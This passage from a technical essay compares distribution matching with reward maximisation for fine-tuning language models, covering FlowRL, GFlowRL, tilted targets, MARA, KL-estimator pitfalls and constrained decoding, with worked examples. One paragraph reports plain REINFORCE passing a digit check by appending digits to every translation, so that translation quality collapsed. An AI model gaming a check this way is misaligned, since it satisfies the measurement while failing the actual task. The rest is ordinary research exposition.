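In practice, each update is computed from only a batch of samples. If ten draws are one A, eight Bs and one C, the ratios P(y)/g(y) are 0, 0.375 and 1.875, and their average over the batch is 0.4875, close to the true Z of 0.5. Dividing by this estimate gives weights of 0, 0.77 and 3.85. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) shows that subtracting a baseline works here as it does in REINFORCE. The baseline for these weights is 1, so subtracting it gives −1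 for A, −0.23 for B and +2.85 for C. In the paper's experiments, the baseline improved stability with small batches, and the generators met their requirements more often.

Korbak and colleagues also explain why matching a target distribution isn't reward maximisation with P(y)/g(y) as the reward. The average of this ratio is Z for every generator g that covers the target, so switching between such generators can't raise it.

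The method works poorly for rare outputs. Reply D never appeared in that batch, so no sample raised its probability directly. If D's probability fell to one in a thousand, most batches would not include it, and when it did appear it would have a weight of 100, so the updates would be very noisy. Parshakova and colleagues had trouble getting the plain version to converge, so they sampled from a frozen copy of the generator and replaced the copy only when the trained version had become better. On random binary strings, where they could compute the target exactly, the trained generator came extremely close to it.

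### Results on language

Khalifa and colleagues compared the distributional method with reward training on 17 yes/no requirements, such as including a certain word or being rated very positive by a classifier. In the positive-sentiment test, they drew 10,000 samples from each generator. A generator trained to maximise P(y) produced the same sentence all 10,000 times, thanking readers for supporting journalism. With a KL-penalised reward, two sentences made up about 80% of the samples. Each example listed for the distributional method occurred once. But its generators did not always meet the requirement, and the success rate was still rising when training stopped after 30,000 steps.

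The biographies show a similar shortfall. The share about women rose from 7.4% to about 36%, against a target of 50%. In another test, the targets were 40% scientists and 40% artists, and the results were about 20% and 32%. When the targets were 100% scientists and 50% women, the results were 75% and 29%. These are large improvements, but they remain far from the targets. Because the targets are explicit, a developer can measure the shortfall and know that the fitting caused it.

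Z differs between prompts, so *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) estimates it separately for each one. In one test, an English–French translation model had to write number words as digits, so that "two" becomes "2" instead of "deux". The original model did this in 0.6% of translations and the trained one in about 70%, with almost no loss of translation quality. Replacing the separate estimates with one running average gave clearly worse results.

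Plain REINFORCE also passed the check in this test, which only looked for the digits, by adding all of them to the end of every translation. The measured quality of its translations collapsed. The filtered target gives such outputs almost no probability because the reference model hardly ever writes them. A KL-penalised version of reward training stayed close to the original model and did not get better at meeting the requirement. Matching did better than both here, though the models were small by today's standards and a different penalty strength might have helped the penalised version.

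### Trajectory balance

A second way of fitting a target comes from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. Researchers developed these models to build objects such as molecules step by step, with probabilities proportional to a positive reward R. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed a loss that for text takes a simple form:

loss(y) = (ln Z + ln g(y) − ln R(y))²

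The program now learns Z together with the generator. If the loss is zero for every output, then g(y) = R(y)/Z, and because g sums to one, Z must be the sum of all the rewards. The generator then samples exactly in proportion to R. The general version has another term for objects that can be built in several orders, but a model that writes from left to right does not need it because it has only one way to produce each text.

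This loss can't use the filtered target as it stands, because the logarithm of a zero reward is undefined. The usual substitute is the tilted target, R(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). For the four replies with a yes/no reward and β at 1, Z is 1.86 and the target probabilities are 0.27, 0.44, 0.22 and 0.07, so reply A keeps a substantial share. With β at 0.1, its share drops below one in 20,000, and the other three shares nearly match the filtered target.

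The loss is practical because the samples can come from an older version of the generator or from another source, as long as they eventually cover every output. When the samples come from the current generator, the average gradient of the loss equals that of the reverse KL, up to a constant factor. *PowerFlow* (2026) uses the loss as a stand-in for minimising reverse KL to a chosen target, and *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) describes versions for other divergences. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) had already trained language models with a related loss, and *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) applied trajectory balance to mathematics and preference training.

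### FlowRL

FlowRL is the best-known attempt to use trajectory balance for long mathematical reasoning. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *FlowRL* that PPO and GRPO concentrate on the dominant kind of solution and neglect rarer valid ones. Their method samples eight solutions per problem, as GRPO might, and standardises the rewards within each group. A small network estimates ln Z from the model's representation of the problem. Clipped importance weights correct for sampling the solutions from a slightly older version of the model.

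They trained two Qwen2.5 base models on mathematics and reported average accuracy over 16 attempts at each problem in six benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | PPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 32.5% | 32.0% | 35.6% |
| 32 billion parameters | 38.3% | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The headline gain of ten points over GRPO thus applies only to the larger model; the gain on the smaller one is about three points. GRPO did better than FlowRL on one benchmark, AMC 2023, at both sizes. On programming problems, a separate model trained with FlowRL reached a Codeforces rating of 1549, compared with 1314 for GRPO and 1403 for PPO.

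It is less clear that matching a distribution caused these gains. Without the importance weights, FlowRL's average with the smaller model fell to 26.7%, well below GRPO's, so implementation details affect the score more than the choice between the two methods. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, FlowRL also led GRPO by less on pass@16 (4.0 points) than on average single-attempt accuracy (4.7 points), whereas we would expect the opposite if it mainly preserved rarer solutions.

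The formula also differs from the paper's description. Zhu and colleagues say that FlowRL matches "the full reward distribution" and samples solutions in proportion to their rewards. Their first target depends on reward alone, but the target they train on multiplies this by the reference model's probability. Two correct solutions with equal rewards therefore keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model. For the four replies, B, C and D would stay at 6 to 3 to 1, and perfect training would preserve the reference model's variety without adding to it.

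A second change makes the target stranger. Solutions can run to 8,000 tokens, and summing that many log-probabilities produced exploding gradients. FlowRL therefore divides the log-probabilities by the length of the output, L. With r̂ for the standardised reward, the loss (leaving out the importance weight) becomes

(ln Z + (1/L) ln g(y) − r̂(y)/β − (1/L) ln p_ref(y))²

Setting this to zero and solving for g gives

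g(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(L × [r̂(y)/β − ln Z])

The tilt now grows with length. FlowRL's setting corresponds to 1/β = 15, and with yes/no rewards, the standardised score of a correct solution exceeds that of an incorrect one by at least 2. For solutions of 1,000 tokens, this raises the odds of a correct solution over an incorrect one by a factor of at least e³⁰⁰⁰⁰. When solutions are of equal length, the target is practically identical to the filtered target. A model that reached it would solve every problem that the reference model can ever solve, so accuracies of 36% and 48% suggest that training stops well short of this target.

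Unequal lengths also distort the mixture. Suppose replies B, C and D have 10, 20 and 40 tokens and the same reward. The filtered target is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the length-normalised optimum is about 0.44, 0.32 and 0.23. D more than doubles its share only because it is longer. Multiplying all the lengths by 100 gives the same figures, since only their ratios matter.

### GFlowRL

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, derive this effect of length but keep the normalisation because it stabilises training. They argue that the lengths of solutions to one problem vary too little for the distortion to matter much. They mainly criticise FlowRL's estimate of Z. When they replaced the learned ln Z with random numbers, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 36.2%, slightly more than with the learned values. Training with the learned version was also unstable, with very large gradients in 55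 of 421 steps.

Noise probably did no harm because ln Z is the same for every sampled solution to a given problem, so it acts as a baseline and leaves the average gradient unchanged. Length normalisation and old samples make this only approximately true for FlowRL. A learned Z may still be useful for choosing which problems to train on. *Beyond Normalization* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) interprets it as a signal of how often the model solves a problem, and reports better results from using it this way.

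GFlowRL drops the extra network and estimates ln Z from the solutions it has already sampled, by averaging

r(y)/β + ln p_ref(y) − ln g(y)

When the generator matches the tilted target, this expression has the same value for every output. In the earlier example with β at 1, each of the four replies gives 0.62, the logarithm of 1.86. At the start of training, when the generator equals the reference model, the average is the group's mean reward divided by β, which is close to the baseline GRPO subtracts. GFlowRL also clips extreme errors so that one odd solution can't dominate an update.

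The smaller Qwen2.5 model averaged 40.9% with GFlowRL, 8.4 points above GRPO. Without clipping it averaged 37.0%, so much of GFlowRL's advantage over FlowRL comes from clipping. The gains were smaller on stronger models. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 78.3% with GFlowRL and 75.8% with GRPO, and one with 235 billion scored 83.4% and 82.4%. The largest model trained for 30 steps with GFlowRL and 100 with GRPO, and it was still improving when training stopped, so this comparison may understate GFlowRL's advantage.

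To measure variety, both papers use a language model as a judge, which reads 16 attempts at a problem and rates from one to five how much their approaches differ. Liu and colleagues report 1.15 for PPO, 1.21 for GRPO, 2.64 for FlowRL and 3.93 for GFlowRL. The differences are large, but they rest on a model's ratings, and FlowRL prompted its judge to look for even subtle differences in method. The judge in that study also rated all attempts at the AIME problems, most of which were wrong. A high score can therefore reflect variety among failed attempts, whereas the argument for matching concerns variety among acceptable outputs.

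Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether a generator reproduces a known target, using an artificial target with three separate peaks. After 500 steps, FlowRL's samples were close to uniform and missed the peaks, with or without a learned Z. Although FlowRL does improve accuracy, this improvement is weak evidence that the method matches its target.

### The scale objection

The main objection to matching is that the target depends on the scale of the score. Squaring the ratings of 9 and 3 in the earlier example raised the better reply's share from 75% to 90% without changing their order. If the user meant only that one reply is better than the other, the ratings don't determine which target is right.

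For tilted targets, the same problem arises in choosing β, which Korbak and colleagues (2022) call a parameter "without a clear meaning". This choice affects performance. When Zhu and colleagues made the penalty three times as strong as in their main experiment, FlowRL's average on the smaller model fell from 35.6% to 31.3%, below GRPO's 32.5%.

The objection is serious for graded scores, such as ratings of style or helpfulness. It does not apply to yes/no requirements, because squaring 0 or 1 leaves it unchanged, or to a requirement for an even split between men and women, because that requirement is itself a frequency.

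The best reply is that scores can reflect how often people pick each output. Suppose people comparing B with D pick D 75% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores, the chance of picking an output is its score divided by the sum of the two scores. Scores of 1 for B and 3 for D therefore predict the 75%, whereas squaring them would predict 90%, so the comparisons can show which scale is right. If the learned reward is the logarithm of such a score, exponentiating it recovers the scale. Adding a constant to every reward only multiplies every score by the same factor, which cancels when the scores are rescaled into probabilities.

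This gives the scale a meaning, but pooled comparisons leave some doubt about what the frequencies represent. A quarter of users may prefer B, in which case returning it sometimes serves them. Or everyone may prefer D and the judges may make a mistake one time in four, in which case a generator that matches the frequencies reproduces their mistakes. Asking the same people to repeat their judgements would help distinguish these cases.

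Even when users' tastes really differ, sampling may not be the best response. If three quarters of users want D and the rest want B, always returning D satisfies 75% of them. Sampling the two replies in those proportions satisfies only 62.5%, because it often gives a user the other group's favourite. If each user sees two replies, sampling them independently satisfies 81%, showing D twice still satisfies 75%, and showing one of each satisfies everyone.

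## The case that reward maximisation is already distribution matching

Developers who train on learned preferences usually subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the reference model. With that penalty, maximising reward is the same as fitting the generator to one particular distribution, the tilted target. This makes reward training a form of distribution matching, although the two previous sections treated them as rivals. If a model trained this way lacks variety, it may be matching a target that also lacks variety, in which case the solution is a better target.

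### From a penalised reward to a tilted target

The penalised objective is the generator's average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model:

J(g) = Σ g(y) r(y) − β KL(g ‖ p_ref)

The tilted target is q*(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln q*(y) − β ln p_ref(y) + β ln Z

Putting this expression into the objective cancels the p_ref terms and leaves

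J(g) = β ln Z − β KL(g ‖ q*)

Z is the same for every generator, so raising J is equivalent to lowering the reverse KL to the tilted target. Korbak and colleagues published this proof in 2022. An earlier paper had mentioned the optimal distribution without deriving it. The identity holds even for a generator that can't reach the target, so a limited model that maximises J gets as close to the target as it can in reverse KL.

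The table checks this on the four replies, with a reward of 1 for B, C and D and 0 for A.

| Generator | Average reward | KL to reference | J at β = 1 | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tilted target for β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Filtered target | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Always B | 1 | 1.20 | −0.20 | 0.88 | 1 |
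| Always D | 1 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 0.70 | 1 |

With β at 1, the highest possible value is ln 1.86 = 0.62, and only the tilted target reaches it. The filtered target falls short by 0.31, which is exactly its reverse KL to the tilted target. With β at 0.1, the tilted target is nearly identical to the filtered one, and both score 0.93.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the same formula as a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence, and the tilted target is the posterior. The prior odds that a reply is acceptable are 1 to 1. With β at 1, the evidence multiplies them by e, to about 2.72 to 1, which is a probability of 73%.

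Khalifa and colleagues choose a target distribution and then approximate it. This reading applies the same two steps to reward training, so a bad result can come from either the choice of target or the approximation. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for an agent's whole sequence of states and uses it to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley go further and argue that reward maximisation contributes little to the success of penalised training. They reason that reward training without a penalty produces degenerate models, while distribution matching without reward maximisation, as in Khalifa and colleagues' method, works well. Later results count against the first half of that argument. NVIDIA's single-task runs had no KL penalty, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero had a very small one, yet accuracy rose a lot in both. Maximising the reward evidently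 improves models by itself when a program can check the answer.

They also argue that a perfect reward would not remove the problem, because nobody wants a language model that only produces its best text. They concede that a user who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the best output, but say that a full distribution still shows how uncertain the model is, and that methods such as majority voting depend on it. They acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why average reward in one set of experiments rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it gives little help in choosing β.

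In principle, penalised training can reach almost any target distribution with the right reward, as with the even split of biographies. For a target q that covers the same outputs as the reference model, that reward is β ln [q(y)/p_ref(y)], which already contains the target's probabilities. Korbak and colleagues therefore place penalised training between the two approaches, because it matches a distribution, but the reward and β determine that distribution, and normally nobody has written it down or looked at it.

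### When the penalty is zero

The derivation divides by β, so it fails at β = 0. The objective is then just the average reward, which is the same for every mixture of B, C and D, as the last column of the table shows. For β just above zero, the optimum is close to the filtered target. At β = 0 that mixture scores no higher than the others, so which one results depends on the path of training.

Sinha, Elango and Liu analyse that path in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They give each outcome its own logit and follow the exact gradient of the average reward in very small steps. If p is an outcome's probability and a its advantage over the current average reward, the log-ratio of outcomes i and j changes at the rate

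d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

B's larger gain in the first training step therefore starts a feedback loop. Solving the equation for the four replies shows that B's share of the acceptable replies rises from 60% to 88% by the time 99% of all replies are acceptable. Its share reaches 96% when 99.9% are acceptable, and continues to rise towards 100%.

The drift needs some failures. If all four replies earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and nothing would move.

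Sinha and colleagues make two claims that go beyond what the theorem supports. The first is that there is a point of no return, after which the outcome with the largest product pa must win. With the graded scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, C starts with the largest product, 0.19 against 0.11 for D. But as C becomes common, the average reward approaches 2 and C's advantage disappears, while D's stays near 1, so D eventually wins. The second is that a KL penalty only delays collapse. The theorem covers only average reward, and for any β above zero the penalised optimum is the tilted target, which gives every reply some probability.

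In practice, a small penalty may still have very little effect. At β = 0.001, the filtered target scores only 0.0005 higher than always returning B, so the penalty barely corrects a training run that has drifted to B.

Their own remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the frequency of the outcome. If a group of ten samples has eight Bs, one C and one A, each B receives 1/0.8 = 1.25 and the C receives 1/0.1 = 10. Training settles where probabilities are proportional to rewards, which gives B, C and D one third each with yes/no rewards, or 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 with the graded scores. This small change to GRPO therefore reaches the proportional target that Welleck and colleagues posited. Long solutions almost never repeat word for word, so the method has to count something coarser, such as final answers.

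They tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems that each have a known, finite set of valid answers, such as all the causal graphs consistent with some observations. The table shows the share of valid answers found in samples from a trained 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
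| GRPO with inverse scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

The improvement is large, and FlowRL, which was designed to preserve variety, did about as badly as GRPO. But without a figure for the untrained model, it's unclear how much of the gap is variety that GRPO destroyed and how much the model never had. Recovery on the causal graphs also ranged from 18% to 44%, depending on the group size and on a floor that keeps rare outcomes from getting enormous weights.

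### The shape of the tilted target

If penalised training matches a distribution, the obvious next step is to work out what the distribution looks like. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, do this by comparing two outputs at a time. Z cancels in the ratio of their target probabilities, leaving

ln [q*(y₁)/q*(y₂)] = ln [p_ref(y₁)/p_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

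The target's log-ratio is the reference model's log-ratio plus the reward gap divided by β. Everything else in their analysis follows from this line.

If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, dividing that gap by β = 0.001, a common setting, gives 100. The target distribution therefore makes the higher-reward output e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. A reward model could easily produce a gap of 0.1 by accident. With graded scores and a small β, the target is in effect a single output, and a perfectly trained model would produce that output almost every time.

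When the rewards are equal, as they are for any two correct answers under a yes/no check, the second term is zero and the reference ratio is unchanged for any β.

| Reply | Reference | Yes/no, β = 1 | Yes/no, β = 0.1 | Graded, β = 1 | Graded, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
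| D | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 removes A from the yes/no target but leaves B, C and D in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. At the optimum, a weaker penalty therefore does not make the rarer of these three solutions more likely relative to the common ones.

When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, β determines how large a reward difference is needed to offset a given ratio of reference probabilities. Under the graded scores, D scores one point higher than C, but the reference model finds C three times as likely. The two are equally likely in the target when β = 1/ln 3 = 0.91, with C more likely above that value and D more likely below it. GX-Chen and colleagues predicted such a crossover at β = 0.132 in a simulation with a hundred tokens, and the preference flipped between 0.15 and 0.10.

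"Mode collapse" fairly describes the last column. The term fits less well when rewards are equal, because any lack of variety among acceptable outputs in the target then comes from the reference model, not the objective.

An entropy bonus behaves differently. GX-Chen and colleagues show that adding η times the generator's entropy to the penalised objective changes the target to

q*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) × exp(r(y)/(β+η))

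The exponent is below one, so it flattens the reference model's distribution. With β and η both at 0.1 and yes/no rewards, D's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.19 and B's falls from 0.60 to 0.47. The bonus doesn't fix the problem with graded scores when both weights are small, because the reward gap still grows exponentially.

### A forward-KL penalty

Since forward KL has a reputation for covering everything, some researchers have replaced the usual penalty with KL(p_ref ‖ g). GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best generator is then

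g(y) = β p_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is a different family of distributions, with no exponential in it. For the four replies with yes/no rewards and β at 0.1, Λ is 1.05 and the probabilities are 0.05, 0.57, 0.29 and 0.10. Reply A keeps almost 5%, compared with less than 0.005% under the usual penalty. With the graded scores, D gets 95% where the usual penalty would give it 99.99%.

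So this penalty is weaker at the same β, but it doesn't change the ratios between equally rewarded replies. B, C and D are again in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1.

Nor does training with it amount to a forward-KL fit. In a forward-KL fit, a fixed target supplies the weights, so the generator's current habits don't affect how much each output matters. Here the reward term still averages over the generator's own outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues try to solve for a fixed target whose forward KL would have the same gradient, and find that the solution contains the generator itself, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward. The intuition about mass-covering therefore does not carry over from the divergence to the penalty. (A later section takes up experiments that compare divergences directly.)

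### Adjusting the rewards

The log-ratio formula also gives the reward gap that would make two outputs equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues build their remedy on it and call it Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. The developer sets a threshold τ for a good output. From each batch of samples, the program picks as its anchor z the good output with the highest reference probability. Every good output then receives

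r(z) + β ln [p_ref(z)/p_ref(y)]

and the other outputs keep their rewards. Among the four replies the anchor is B. C is half as likely under the reference model, so it gains β ln 2, and D is a sixth as likely, so it gains β ln 6.

| Reply | Reward | Adjusted, β = 1 | Target, β = 1 | Adjusted, β = 0.1 | Target, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.00 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.33 |
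| C | 1 | 1.69 | 0.28 | 1.07 | 0.33 |
| D | 1 | 2.79 | 0.28 | 1.18 | 0.33 |

With the KL penalty included, the reference probability of a good output cancels, leaving a constant minus β ln g(y). Among good outputs, the generator therefore receives less reward for those it already produces often. In effect, MARA is an entropy bonus applied only to outputs above the threshold. It doesn't need a second model to determine whether two outputs differ.

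For open-ended text, however, MARA's exact target would be a strange choice, because it gives equal probability to every *string* above the threshold, including strings that the reference model would almost never write. Suppose a thousand garbled replies also pass the check, with a combined probability of 0.001 under the reference model. The filtered target gives these replies a combined probability of 0.2%, while MARA's target at a small β gives them 99.7%. Real training rarely samples such strings and stops long before the optimum, which is probably why the method works at all. A good result with MARA is therefore weak evidence that its target is desirable.

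### Tests of MARA

In the cleanest test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. They trained the model several times at each of several values of β. With ordinary penalised training, all but one run ended with the model giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model was already more likely to give. With MARA, the model in many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

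MARA clearly helped, but the target doesn't explain why ordinary training failed. With equal rewards, the tilted target keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Runs that collapsed onto 2 moved away from that ratio, so they can't have been matching the target. Sinha and colleagues' feedback loop, together with a penalty too weak to counteract it, explains this result better.

In the second test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real users' chat requests, using a learned reward model to score its responses. They then gave the model creative questions and scored its answers with a different reward model and three measures of variety. RLOO is a relative of GRPO that uses the average reward of the other samples as its baseline.

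| Model | Training reward | Other reward model | Variety of word sequences | Variety of embeddings | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

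MARA did best on the second reward model and on variety of wording. In the embedding column, which measures variety using numerical summaries of meaning, every trained model was less varied than the base model, and MARA under the usual penalty was the least varied of all. On the project page for the 2026 conference version, GX-Chen and colleagues describe MARA as improving diversity "with no loss in quality", but the embedding column does not support the diversity claim. The count of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version stands out on that measure. MARA plausibly produced more varied wording and perhaps a few more distinct ideas.

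In a third test, on models that propose drug molecules, MARA produced 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules than the baseline. Broader measures of structural variety stayed about the same.

### Best-of-N and the tilted target

Best-of-N uses no penalty and no training, but with yes/no scores and random tie-breaking it samples exactly from a tilted target. For the four replies, best-of-4 returns an acceptable reply 15 times as often as A, which matches the tilted target for β = 1/ln 15, or about 0.37.

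The match is only approximate when scores are graded. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.57 from the reference model, and the tilted target with the same divergence has a β of 0.97.

| Reply | Best-of-4, graded | Tilted target, β = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.19 | 0.30 |

The tilted target has an average score of 1.80, and best-of-4 has an average of 1.71. The tilted target's average must be at least as high, because no other distribution at that distance from the reference model has a higher one.

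Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, derive the condition under which best-of-N and the tilted target agree exactly, assuming no two outputs tie. Let F be an output's rank, measured as the share of reference outputs that score no higher than it does. Best-of-N multiplies the output's reference probability by a factor proportional to F raised to the power N − 1, while the tilted target multiplies it by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). The factors agree only if the reward r is a constant plus (N − 1)β ln F, and there is no reason to expect a typical learned reward to take that form.

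They also prove that the KL divergence between the two distributions, divided by the number of tokens, goes to zero as outputs get longer. Earlier work had shown this for independently drawn tokens. The new proof lets each token depend on a fixed window of earlier ones, which is closer to real text. It still assumes that the reward is a sum of local rewards along the text, so it doesn't cover a reward that checks only the final answer. N must also grow exponentially with length. At a divergence of 0.1 per token, an output of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 draws and one of 1,000 tokens needs e¹⁰⁰. The theorem explains why the two methods often behave alike, but for long outputs it requires more draws than anyone can run.

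### When the code optimises a different penalty

The whole argument so far assumes that training follows the gradient of the penalty as written. Often it doesn't. Programs can only estimate the penalty from samples. With ρ = p_ref(y)/g(y), the three common estimators for a sample y are

K1 = −ln ρ

K2 = ½ (ln ρ)²

K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

K1 and K3 both average to KL(g ‖ p_ref), and K3 usually varies less from sample to sample. K2 is slightly off on average but close when the two models are similar.

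Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that a good estimate of a quantity can still have the wrong gradient. Changing a model affects an average over its own samples by changing both the value computed for each sample and how often each sample appears. Automatic differentiation of the estimate treats the samples as fixed, so it misses the change in how often they appear.

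It therefore matters whether the program subtracts the estimate from the reward as a fixed number or adds it to the loss, the quantity that the software differentiates. The drifted generator from the previous section, for example, returns A, B, C and D with probabilities of 0.10, 0.80, 0.08 and 0.02. A correct penalty should push B down, since the reference model returns it only 30% of the time. The table shows the average push on each logit from the penalty alone.

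| Estimator and place | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward (correct) | +0.22 | −0.34 | +0.09 | +0.03 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.18 | +0.16 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| K3 in the loss | +0.40 | −0.50 | +0.07 | +0.03 |

K1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty, because its gradient, ∇ ln g(y), averages to zero. K1 in the reward is correct for the same reason, since the gradient term that this placement leaves out is the one that averages to zero. K3 in the reward pushes B *up*, further from the reference model.

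When K3 is placed in the loss, as in GRPO's published description, its gradient is that of the forward-KL penalty, KL(p_ref ‖ g). Tang and Munos confirmed in small simulations that training then settles on β p_ref/(Λ − r) rather than the tilted target. They call this effect incidental because it comes entirely from the term ρ − 1, which K3 includes only to reduce noise. Doubling that term would leave the estimate correct on average but double the strength of the penalty.

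Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested these four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. K1 in the loss was often unstable. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried, as expected from the table. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, and K1 in the reward gave the better models. At β = 0.05, its average relative gain over K3 in the loss was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. The ranking of the two methods was consistent, but the pattern across tasks differs between the two models, so the exact figures may not generalise.

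K2 has the correct gradient when used in the loss, provided that it treats the whole output as one unit. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses it for this reason in diffusion language models, which do not write from left to right. In those models, K3 in the loss caused severe instability and gradient spikes, although Shah and colleagues found it stable. One likely reason for the difference is that the diffusion work computes ρ for a whole sequence, where it can become enormous, while GRPO computes it for each token.

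Summing separate token losses also ignores how an early token affects which later tokens the model will see. Tang and Munos show that when K3 is placed in the loss and summed over tokens, its gradient does not match even part of the gradient of any known divergence between whole outputs. The forward-KL formula is therefore exact for the four replies, each treated as a single unit, but not for long texts. GRPO in this form may well settle on a stable mixture, but we can't tell which one from either formula.

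## What it takes to sample from a chosen target

Training a generator towards a target distribution often leaves the generator well short of it, as with the biographies that reached 36% women instead of 50%. A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and try to sample from the target when a request arrives. The method that takes the least compute is to adjust each next-token distribution during generation, as temperature and top-p do. But this generally gives the wrong distribution over whole outputs, and the error can be large.

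### Adjusting one token at a time

Suppose an output has a 0.6 probability of beginning with X and a 0.4 probability of beginning with Y. Ten equally likely endings can follow X, but only one can follow Y, so each X output has probability 0.06 and the Y output has probability 0.4. To favour probable outputs, a developer might square each output's probability and then rescale the results to sum to 1. Squaring gives the ten X outputs a combined weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 and the Y output a weight of 0.4² = 0.16. After rescaling, the Y output has a probability of about 0.82.

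A temperature of 0.5 also squares probabilities, but a decoder applies it to one token at a time. For the first token, the squares are 0.36 for X and 0.16 for Y, which gives Y only 31% after normalising. The endings after X stay equally likely, so later tokens don't correct this.

The right weight for a first token is its squared probability times the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible continuations. Token-level temperature leaves out that sum, which is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for X and 1 for Y. Changing the temperature doesn't help, because every positive temperature keeps X more likely than Y.

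Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, prove the same point with a tree in which the first tokens A and B are equally likely. A leads to two outputs with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and B leads to two with 0.25 each. Squaring the probability of each whole output and renormalising raises the probability of A to 57.6%. Token-level temperature leaves it at 50%, even with a different temperature at every step.

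They also built a sampler for the whole-output version. It draws complete texts from GPT-2, discards the most probable ones, and accepts each of the others with a chance that rises with its probability. Human raters judged the results worse than those of ordinary token-by-token decoders. Sampling more faithfully from a target therefore doesn't help if the target is bad. The next section considers whether the target used in power sampling is a good one.

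### Blocking forbidden tokens

Much software needs output in a strict format, such as JSON or a database query. Constrained decoding enforces the format by masking tokens. At each step, a checker blocks every token that would make valid output impossible, and the decoder rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens to sum to one. According to *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026), this method is now common in commercial systems, including OpenAI's API.

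Suppose a rule permits the one output that starts with Y but only one of the ten that start with X. The reference model gives these two permitted outputs probabilities of 0.4 and 0.06, so under the filtered target X should appear 0.06/0.46 = 13% of the time. Masking can't block X as a first token, because one valid ending remains, so the model still samples X 60% of the time. Masking then blocks the other nine endings, leaving only the valid one. Every output satisfies the rule, but X appears more than four times as often as it would under the filtered target.

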